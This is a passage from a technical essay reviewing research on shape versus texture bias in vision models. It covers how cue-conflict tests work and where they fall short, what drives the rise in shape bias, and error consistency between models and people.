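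In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high shape bias, such as this network's 81%, means that a network recognises whole shapes much as people do. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so only the arrangement can tell them apart. A network scores a point if it names both objects correctly, which guessing among nine categories would achieve about 1% of the time.

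BagNets scored near chance, as expected. Networks trained on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but scored little or no better on the anagrams. Across the models that Doshi and colleagues tested, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. Stylised training apparently teaches a network to ignore misleading surface patterns, and perhaps to use contours within small regions, but not much about how the parts of an object fit together.

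### Preferring a cue and depending on it

The cue-conflict test shows which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two agree, since a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cue preference, which is the cue a model follows when the two conflict, from feature reliance, which is how much successful recognition depends on each cue.

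Suppose a network adds up points of evidence for each class. The texture of a class contributes 3 points and its shape 2, while the strongest wrong class usually has 1. Given a cat with elephant skin, the network classifies it as an elephant by 3 points to 2. It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is 0%, even though shape alone would usually be enough for it to identify the class.

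On an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 5 points and the strongest wrong class scores 1. "Cat" still scores 2 points without the texture and 3 without the shape, so the network can recognize the cat from either cue alone, even though it always follows texture when the two conflict. If the strongest wrong class usually scored 2.5 points, the network would fail without the texture but still succeed without the shape, and its shape bias would be 0% in both cases.

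A network with a low shape bias could therefore depend on texture to any degree. The Reliance premise is that, in ordinary classification, networks rely on features people do not, so a preference for texture over shape when the two conflict is only indirect evidence for it.

### Problems with the images and the score

One weakness of the cue-conflict test, even as a measure of preference, is that style transfer spreads the texture over the entire image, including the background. If the object fills a third of the picture, the other two-thirds shows only texture. A network that averages evidence over the image will then favour the texture for that reason alone.

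Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested this by fading the background to white. They also replaced the classification task with one adapted from research on children, which checked whether a network's internal values for each cue-conflict image were closer to those for an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50's values were closer to those for the shape match only 2% of the time with the original backgrounds, but slightly more than half the time with white ones. The original classification task gave a very similar pattern.

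The size of this change shows that much of the measured texture bias came from the background. But the matching task has its own problem, because an untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong shape bias. In the first experiment, the matching shapes were in exactly the same place, so a network could match them just by comparing pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the shapes to random positions, the scores varied more between models but stayed above chance.

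Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise three further objections.

First, style transfer neither separates shape from texture cleanly nor balances them. Contours from the texture photograph often remain visible, so a model whose answer counts as "texture" may be responding to a small shape. In other images one cue hides the other. One keyboard, for example, was covered so heavily with elephant skin that nobody could recognise it. The method also defines texture by a CNN's features rather than by human judgement. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), 51 people picked the odd one out of three textures. Their performance fitted the internal representations of three vision transformers better than those of VGG-19, a CNN that researchers commonly use to generate textures.

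Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. This difference would raise the shape bias even of someone with no preference. If such a person recognised the two cues independently, and picked one at random after recognising both, they would answer with the shape on about 62% of images and with the texture on about 26%, for a shape bias of 71%. People's actual shape bias is 95.9%, so they do seem to prefer shape, but part of the gap between people and networks comes from textures that people can't identify.

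The icons on the response screen may have added to the gap. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the icons were silhouettes, which could steer an uncertain observer towards the matching shape.

Kim and colleagues' second objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network uses either shape or texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise only because a network has become worse at recognising textures.

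The third objection is that the test restricts the possible answers. If a network's most probable label is "rabbit", which is not among the 16 categories, the test records its next choice from the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed any label, the CNNs named the shape category for 4% of images on average and the texture category for 21%. About three-quarters of their first answers named neither. But the restriction makes little difference to the best-known result. Kim and colleagues measured a standard ResNet-50's shape bias as 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

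### Removing one cue at a time

To measure dependence directly, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in each image and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Each change targets a different cue:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
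- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people saw one version of each photograph for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a list of words instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

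| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images were smoothed to remove much of their texture, but only 28% when they were cut into small pieces and shuffled. A small part of the second loss came from the scoring rule, which counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable answer instead, the figure was 36%. They conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shuffling hurt performance more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes.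 The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

These dependencies also vary with the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on satellite and aerial photographs, smoothing the texture reduced performance much more. On most of the medical datasets they tested, removing colour reduced performance the most. A model's reliance on a cue therefore reflects what predicts the labels in its dataset, as with non-robust features.

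However, shuffling removes more than local shape. Each piece in a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels across, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel squares in the shuffled image lie entirely inside one piece. A 33-pixel BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged, but shuffling would still put a false edge through almost all of them. About 65% of 9-pixel patches would remain whole. Failure on shuffled images therefore shows that a network needs intact regions larger than a few pixels, but not whether it uses the contours or the surface patterns in those regions.

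The false edges between shuffled pieces lower accuracy by themselves. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges over the original image, leaving the pieces in place. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these images and 7% on the shuffled ones. The edges alone therefore caused about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours.

The two treatments may also differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could therefore mean only that shuffling destroys more shape than smoothing destroys texture. Jiang and colleagues add that these shape measures are unreliable because they fall sharply when the whole image moves sideways by five pixels, which does not change what it shows.

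Jiang and colleagues therefore compared treatments that remove similar amounts of information about the category. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed how well these separate the categories:

$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}},\qquad \text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is the fraction by which an alteration reduces J, the measure of how distinct the categories are. It is 0 if J is unchanged and 0.75 if J falls from 4 to 1. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image smoothly, without cutting it up. At comparable SDI values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert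 and colleagues' result.

Their comparison is fairer in principle but also has weaknesses. They fitted the feature space to the same 800 original images on which they measured J. With up to 512 dimensions for 800 images, the fit probably makes the original categories look more distinct than they are. SDI would then partly measure how far an alteration moves images from those used in the fit, as well as how much category information it removes. Blur also weakens contours, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements a typical Gaussian blur left only 66% of the shape. Smooth warping may leave most local shapes usable, since a warped beak is still recognisably a beak.

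Which cue looks more important seems to depend on the treatment. Shuffling damages small shapes badly, warping damages them less, and blur damages both small shapes and textures. Both studies are consistent with a network that depends on detailed information in small regions, whether contours or surface patterns.

### REFINED-BIAS

REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues' replacement for the cue-conflict test, presents shape and texture separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as cheetah and strawberry, with 300 images per category. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People identified the shapes 99% of the time and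 the textures 87% of the time, so both cues are much clearer than in the cue-conflict images.

A network can answer with any label. Its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct labels for three images rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues report shape and texture sensitivity separately, and also compute a preference by dividing one by the sum of the two.

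| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, mixed and masked training images | 0.83 | 0.67 | 20.5% |
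| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |

The last column shows Kim and colleagues' own measurements. These differ from the original results for some networks, such as AlexNet, perhaps because the team tested different trained copies.

Several rows show that the ratio can be misleading. AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16 but is much worse at recognising shapes. Training ResNet-50 on mixed and partly masked images made it better at recognising both shapes and textures but slightly lowered its shape bias. Strong adversarial training raised shape bias to 74%, but the network was worse than the standard one at recognising both shapes and textures.

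As their design requires, the BagNets recognise textures well and contours poorly, and their shape sensitivity rises with patch size. Across the CNNs tested, networks whose units respond to larger regions had higher shape sensitivity, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Among 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both shape and texture, so a network can evidently use one cue well without ignoring the other.

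Kim and colleagues checked REFINED-BIAS against their expectations that four groups of training methods would increase the preference for shape and that adversarial training would leave it unchanged. Its results matched all five expectations, while those of the cue-conflict test did not. The expectation about adversarial training may be wrong, however, which weakens this support for REFINED-BIAS. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks change larger patterns that people can recognise. Such a network might well classify an image by its large shape rather than its fine texture when the two conflict, even if it is poor at recognising white outlines on black.

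The near-equal scores for the standard ResNet-50 do not show that it uses shape and texture equally in ordinary photographs, because the two scores come from different categories and depend on how easy those categories are. When Kim and colleagues used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, the effects of the four shape-promoting methods were no longer statistically significant. The test measures what a network can do with an isolated cue, and comparing scores between networks is safer than comparing shape scores with texture scores.

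### Texture, local shape or local information

The early networks clearly preferred texture in cue-conflict images where the texture covered the whole picture. It is much less clear whether they depended on texture in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when researchers smoothed the images to weaken texture, and whether texture or shape matters more seems to depend on how researchers weaken each. The claim that these networks depended mainly on local shape is no better supported, because shuffling the pieces of an image damages small textures as well as small shapes.

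There is better evidence that models rely on local information in general. Local information is enough for BagNets to classify most ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 combined distant parts of an image in a nearly additive way, and training on stylised images hardly improved performance on visual anagrams. But deeper networks did not rely only on local information. ResNet-50 was more than twice as sensitive to shape as the 33-pixel BagNet, and distant parts of an image interacted more in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16.

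The ontology argument depends little on which of these descriptions is right, because the Reliance premise only requires that networks and people rely on different things. Burgert and colleagues found a large difference when they tested both on the same altered photographs. People kept 76% of their accuracy on finely shuffled images, although they saw each one only briefly, while the standard ResNet-50 kept 28%. Later networks narrow the gap, which bears on the Persistence premise.

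Beaks and lettering fail Opacity, as texture does, because people can see them and only give them a different weight than models do. The fingers in the tench photographs are a hidden but describable feature. Nobody chose them as a sign of the fish, but Brendel and Bethge found them by looking at the highest-scoring patches and could explain them in a sentence.

Local cues might still be so numerous that together they have no short description. Brendel and Bethge think that current networks base their decisions on many weak local regularities. Each one might be easy to describe, but a full account of a single decision would list hundreds of them. In a BagNet, one could at least read off each patch's contribution, because the network only averages them. In an ordinary deep network, the effect of one part can depend on the others, so a list of parts would leave out some of what the network uses.

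## How shape bias changes with architecture, training and scale

The Persistence premise requires more capable models to keep relying on features that people do not rely on. Texture is a poor candidate for such a feature. On cue-conflict images, a standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 20%, but by 2023 some models matched or exceeded the 96% shape bias of people. These models were mostly larger and trained on more data, but they also differed from the ResNet-50 in many other ways.

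### Where the texture preference came from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The cleanest test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples to do so. The texture preference therefore seems to come from how CNNs are trained on ImageNet rather than an inability to learn shape.

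One cause of texture bias is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to make them more varied. The standard method enlarges a random crop that can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of a cat may contain fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

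They then went back to random crops and added other changes one by one. The table shows how often the network named the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image.

| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Named shape | Named texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
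| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on 75% of images, not 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The network's design and size are the same in every row, so augmentation and longer training were enough to turn a texture preference into a shape preference. The network also named the shape more than three times as often, so shape bias did not rise only because it got worse at recognizing textures.

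The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive method SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on labels with the same augmentation. Training a network to predict how far an image had been rotated gave a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. Nearly all of that increase came from worse texture recognition. The rotation-trained network identified the shape in 14.2% of images instead of 13.5%, and the texture in 29.8% instead of 48.2%. With texture recognition unchanged, its shape bias would have been only about 23%.

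Changes to the architecture had little effect in these experiments. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with a form of attention lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 15% and 37%.

### Shape information that a network has but does not use

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-biased networks contain information about shape. They froze networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and recorded their internal values for cue-conflict images. Then they trained one linear classifier to predict the shape category from those values and another to predict the texture category. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25% of the time.

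The linear classifiers recovered the shape from AlexNet's last convolutional layer on 77.9% of images and the texture on 65.6%. For the corresponding stage of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. But ResNet-50 itself named the shape on only 12% to 16% of cue-conflict images, depending on how its training images were cropped. Some of the shape information disappears just before the output. In ResNet-50, this happens when the network averages its values over all positions in the image, which removes information about where each part was.

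A network's answers show only which variables affect its output, but its ontology also includes variables that it represents and does not use. If ResNet-50 represents shape but classifies by texture, it differs from a person only in the weight it gives to shape, which is the mildest grade of difference. In that case, a simple classifier could recover the shape from an earlier layer.

However, decoding shape from a network is limited evidence that the network has a concept of shape, because the pixels of an image also contain its shape. A linear classifier can do little computation, so its success suggests that the network has already made shape easy to decode. But this may come partly from the network's architecture rather than its training, since Tartaglini and colleagues found a fairly strong shape preference even in an untrained ResNet-50. The classifiers might also have recognised small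 pieces of contour rather than whole shapes.

### The rise from 2021 to 2023

Vision transformers became a serious alternative to CNNs around 2021. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found them more shape-biased than CNNs by default. CLIP, also released in 2021, combines an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures with their captions. It classifies an image by finding the class description that fits it best.

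In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with about 22 billion weights, on roughly 4 billion images with 30,000 possible labels. They then trained it further on ImageNet at three image resolutions. The version for images 384 pixels across had a shape bias of 87%, the highest anyone had recorded at the time.

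Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, soon reported higher scores from image generators they had converted into classifiers. The next table gives their figures, with accuracy averaged over 17 collections of unusual or distorted images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.3 million training images | 21% | 56% |
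| ViT-L, a vision transformer, 14 million training images | 42% | 73% |
| CLIP, 80 wordings of each class description | 57% | 71% |
| CLIP, one wording | 80% | 55% |
| ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 87% | 80% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |

People's shape bias averages 96%, and individuals range from 92% to 99%, so all three generators fall within the human range. Shape bias and accuracy do not always rise together. CLIP became much more accurate when given 80 prompt wordings instead of one, but its shape bias fell by 23 points.

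### How a generative classifier assigns labels

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each class given the image, whereas a generative classifier estimates the probability of the image given each class. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' theorem the class that makes the image most probable is also the most probable class given the image.

Parti builds up an image piece by piece and can calculate this probability directly. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, so Jaini and colleagues had to approximate it:

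1. Add random noise to the test image.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each class, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original image.
4. Repeat with other noise and choose the class with the smallest average distance.

In symbols, the chosen class is

$$\tilde{y}=\arg\min_{y_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde{x}_\theta(x_t,y_k,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

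Here x is the image, x_t is the image after adding noise ε at level t, and x̃_θ is the model's reconstruction under the prompt for class y_k. The weight w_t is e^(−7t), where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (the most noise), so a reconstruction at level 0.5 counts about 3% as much as one at a level near 0.

Jaini and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions usually lacked the misleading texture. They suggested that learning to remove noise makes a model rely on coarse structure. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel averages out more over a large region than over a small one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, its average over a 2-by-2 patch has a standard deviation of 0.35, and its average over a 20-by-20 patch only 0.035. The outline of a dog can therefore remain visible in noise that hides a faint pattern of fur.

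To test this explanation, they trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on ordinary cue-conflict images, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. The network was the same size, but it trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90.

The 57% is the better measure of what the network learned. Noise in the test images hides their texture, so the network's answers would shift towards shape even if its preference had not changed. Noise in the test images also lowered accuracy on the 17 collections to 43%, while noise in training alone left accuracy almost unchanged at 57%.

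Learning to remove noise does not fully explain the generators' shape-bias scores, because Parti does not learn that way and still scored 92%. Low resolution may have raised Imagen's score, since images only 64 pixels across lose much of their fine texture, but Stable Diffusion scored 93% at 512 pixels. The generators also learned from captions. Jaini and colleagues found that two models trained to write captions were more shape-biased than most ordinary classifiers, but less so than the text-to-image generators.

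### Vision-language models and prompts

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network, often CLIP, to a language model that answers questions. Gavrikov and colleagues showed such models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they asked for a short description instead, most models scored between 54.1% and 73.2%, with outliers as low as 38.2%. Most of these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were biased towards shape, but less strongly than ViT-22B or the image generators.

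The wording of the prompt can change a model's shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective prompts. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 varied between 49% and 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. Prompts for texture usually had more effect than prompts for shape, since the models already favored shape when the prompt was neutral.

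People respond to instructions in a similar way. Participants whom Geirhos and colleagues told to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%, roughly 26 points lower than with neutral instructions. People and InternVL-Chat evidently have access to both shape and texture, and instructions change which one they report.

Gavrikov and colleagues also looked for the stage at which a model settles on one cue. The models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of their own image networks, so the language model does not simply reproduce the image network's bias. In the three models whose answer probabilities they examined, one option usually received nearly all the probability. In one of these, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the top two options on only 17.7% of images. The image network apparently supplies both cues, and the language model then drops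 one. As with ResNet-50, the output alone would be misleading about what the model represents.

### Raising shape bias without a larger model

Three recent studies changed a model's training, or followed its progress, while keeping its size the same or nearly so.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of one CLIP model from the start of training to the 65th epoch (pass through the data). Texture bias was strong early on and declined as classification accuracy rose. A texture preference can therefore be a stage of training, and a model with little training may look more texture-biased than its design requires. The study covers only one model, so other designs may develop differently.

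Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the way human eyesight matures. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. The researchers combined decades of measurements into three curves running from birth to age 25, and used them to alter the training images:

- Acuity. They blurred the images heavily at first and less as the simulated age increased.
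- Contrast sensitivity. They split each image into wave patterns of different widths and deleted the weak ones. One setting that they tried initially deletes any pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power.
- Colour. They mixed each image with a grey copy, and gradually reduced the share of grey.

ResNet-50s trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. On the same photographs, one version of the developmental training gave a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. Another reached a shape bias of 83% but lost about four points of accuracy, and a third reached a shape bias of 90%.

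Contrast mattered more than blur. In one comparison, all three changes together gave a shape bias of 85%, the contrast changes alone gave 73%, and blur alone gave 41%. Lu and colleagues explain that blurring leaves weak, coarse patterns in place, and these carry little information about an object's structure. Applying the same alterations in random order gave a lower shape bias than the developmental order, so the result does not come only from the variety of images.

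Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, used pretrained language models to help train image networks. One method adds a penalty to the loss when the network's representations of two images are more or less similar than the written descriptions of their classes. The other inserts a frozen part of a language model between the image network and its output. Both methods shifted small networks from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images. The first also raised accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet from 58.7% to 65.6%. Class descriptions don't include the texture of a particular photograph, so the penalty may discourage a network from grouping images by surface appearance alone.

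### Whether scale causes the rise

Dehghani and colleagues list ViT-22B's shape bias among the benefits of scale. On this view, a small model trained on little data learns whatever shortcuts work, while a larger one with more data learns the more general regularities that people also use. Another explanation is that shape bias became a benchmark after 2018, and researchers then chose data, augmentation and designs that increased it while their models also happened to grow. If the first explanation is right, texture bias should keep fading as models grow, without special effort. If the second is right, models may resemble people only in the ways that researchers have thought to measure.

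The comparison between ViT-22B and earlier models can't settle this. ViT-22B had nearly 300 times as many training images as the ViT-L in the table, and it also had more weights and differed in resolution and fine-tuning. Vision transformers can also differ in patch size. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares two transformers of almost equal size, one with patches 8 pixels across, which gets 85.6% on ImageNet, and one with patches 32 pixels across, which gets 79.1%. If larger patches mainly harmed texture recognition, they would raise shape bias without improving shape recognition, just as training on rotation did.

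Training towards the benchmark explains some results well. Geirhos and colleagues designed Stylized-ImageNet to make texture useless, and Lu and colleagues chose their settings by comparing shape bias and accuracy across many combinations on a smaller dataset. It poorly explains the results for image generators, whose developers did not build them to classify anything. It also poorly explains the ViT-22B result, since Dehghani and colleagues changed the standard design to make training faster and more stable, although they knew the benchmark and their headline figure is for one of three fine-tuned versions.

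The image generators had a higher shape bias than ViT-22B although they were smaller and learned from less data, which complicates the case for scale. A ResNet-50 can score anywhere from about 20% to 90% depending on its training. A high score therefore does not require a large model, and nobody has shown that size alone is enough to produce one.

More training data is a more likely cause of shape bias. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares 1,038 models on how strongly they join separate elements into a contour, and finds that this tendency increases with the size of the training set. Models trained directly to join such elements also acquired a shape bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) studies a different weakness, reliance on cues that tend to accompany a class, but its method could help settle this dispute. It compares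 groups of models that differ only in size and others that differ only in training data. Data was the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance to misleading cues.

The evidence favours training data and augmentation over model size as the main causes of changes in shape bias, though larger models may be needed to make full use of very large datasets. To test this directly, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same images, with the same augmentation and patch size, and report shape and texture recognition separately.

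### High shape bias without human-like use of shape

A model with a high shape-bias score usually follows shape when shape and texture conflict but, as the visual anagrams showed, it may not recognise whole shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues tested this with pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as buildings or trees, together form the outline of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape 8.7% of the time. One trained on stylised images scored 14.3% despite its high shape bias, and the most shape-biased of the developmentally trained networks scored 36.2%. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that a network trained for shape bias joined contour elements barely half as strongly as people do.

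Lu and colleagues also gave the hidden-shape test to three large commercial or openly released models and told them to look for the shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it 21.2% of the time, GPT-4o 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these figures are not a guide to the leading models of late 2026.

Models that follow shape do not always rely on coarse structure. Gavrikov and colleagues made pictures that combine the coarse content of one photograph with the fine detail of another. InternVL-Chat 1.1 prefers shape on cue-conflict images, but when its answer matched one of the two photographs, it matched the one supplying the coarse content only 34.5% of the time. Fine detail includes sharp edges as well as texture, so the model may have been following small contours.

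A stronger shape bias can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with one made more shape-biased by filters that cover wider areas. With only the final layer retrained for each task, the shape-biased network was more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Many breeds have similar outlines, and people also use the coat to tell them apart. Texture features therefore remain useful in a capable general model, even if it classifies by shape when texture and shape conflict.

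Even with these limits, Persistence fails for texture. The strong preference for texture over shape came from particular training methods, and later models show it weakly or not at all. But a model whose texture bias declines can still become less like people in other ways. As the texture bias of the CLIP model declined during training, its internal values became worse at predicting how badly people think a distortion has damaged a picture.

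## Differences from human vision that remain when shape bias is high

Even if a model classifies images by shape as often as people do, other differences from human vision could persist. The model might make different mistakes, change its answer where people would not, or group objects differently.

### Errors on the same images

Two observers who each classify 90% of images correctly may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If observers i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

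$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement, c_obs:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each 90% accurate would be expected to agree on 82% of images by chance (0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82). If they agree on 85%, their error consistency is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Out of 1,000 images, each observer gets 100 wrong, and 25 of these errors fall on the same images, compared with 10 expected by chance. If all 100 errors fell on the same images, error consistency would be 1. Scores from small tests are noisy. With 160 images, the number in two of the original experiments, two observers with this accuracy and unrelated errors would score 0.17 or more roughly one time in twenty.

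Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, error consistency between CNNs and people was close to zero. Error consistency among people was well above chance, so random human mistakes cannot explain the low consistency with CNNs. Error consistency was even higher among the CNNs, although their designs differed.

Later models make more human-like errors, but no model tested in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another. The study reanalysed people's answers to images distorted in 65 combinations of type and strength. It grouped the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy, left out those that reduced people to guessing, and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Vision-language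 models such as CLIP made the most consistently human-like errors. Under severe blur or noise, CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, while vision transformers did about as well as the vision-language models.

In one study, vision transformers' errors on mildly distorted images resembled human errors less than CNNs' errors did, although vision transformers tend to have a higher shape bias and were usually more accurate on undistorted images. A higher shape bias therefore does not guarantee more human-like errors. Only four people saw each distortion, and the study did not include the leading models of 2026.

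The best models now match or exceed human accuracy. On *LAION-C* (2025), a collection of heavily distorted images, the best model roughly matched the best person on three kinds of distortion and did far better on three others, including images partly covered by stickers or geometric shapes. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that withstands a distortion better than people do must use features that people ignore or give less weight. If so, high accuracy can be a sign of non-human features.

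### Following shape and still being easy to fool

The cue-conflict test cannot detect adversarial weakness. Suppose a network gives 5 points to the class whose shape it finds in an image and 3 points to the class whose texture it finds. It chooses the shape class for every cue-conflict image, so its shape bias is 100%. Suppose it also responds to a faint pattern that can add 10 points to "dog" but is absent from the cue-conflict images. An ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" 8 points, 5 for shape and 3 for texture, so adding the pattern to the photograph can make the network answer "dog".

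CLIP is a real example. It follows shape more often than texture, yet Salvatore and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also measured how varied a set of images CLIP accepts as a strong match for a description. Their measure, the participation ratio, counts the directions in which a set of images varies substantially:

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

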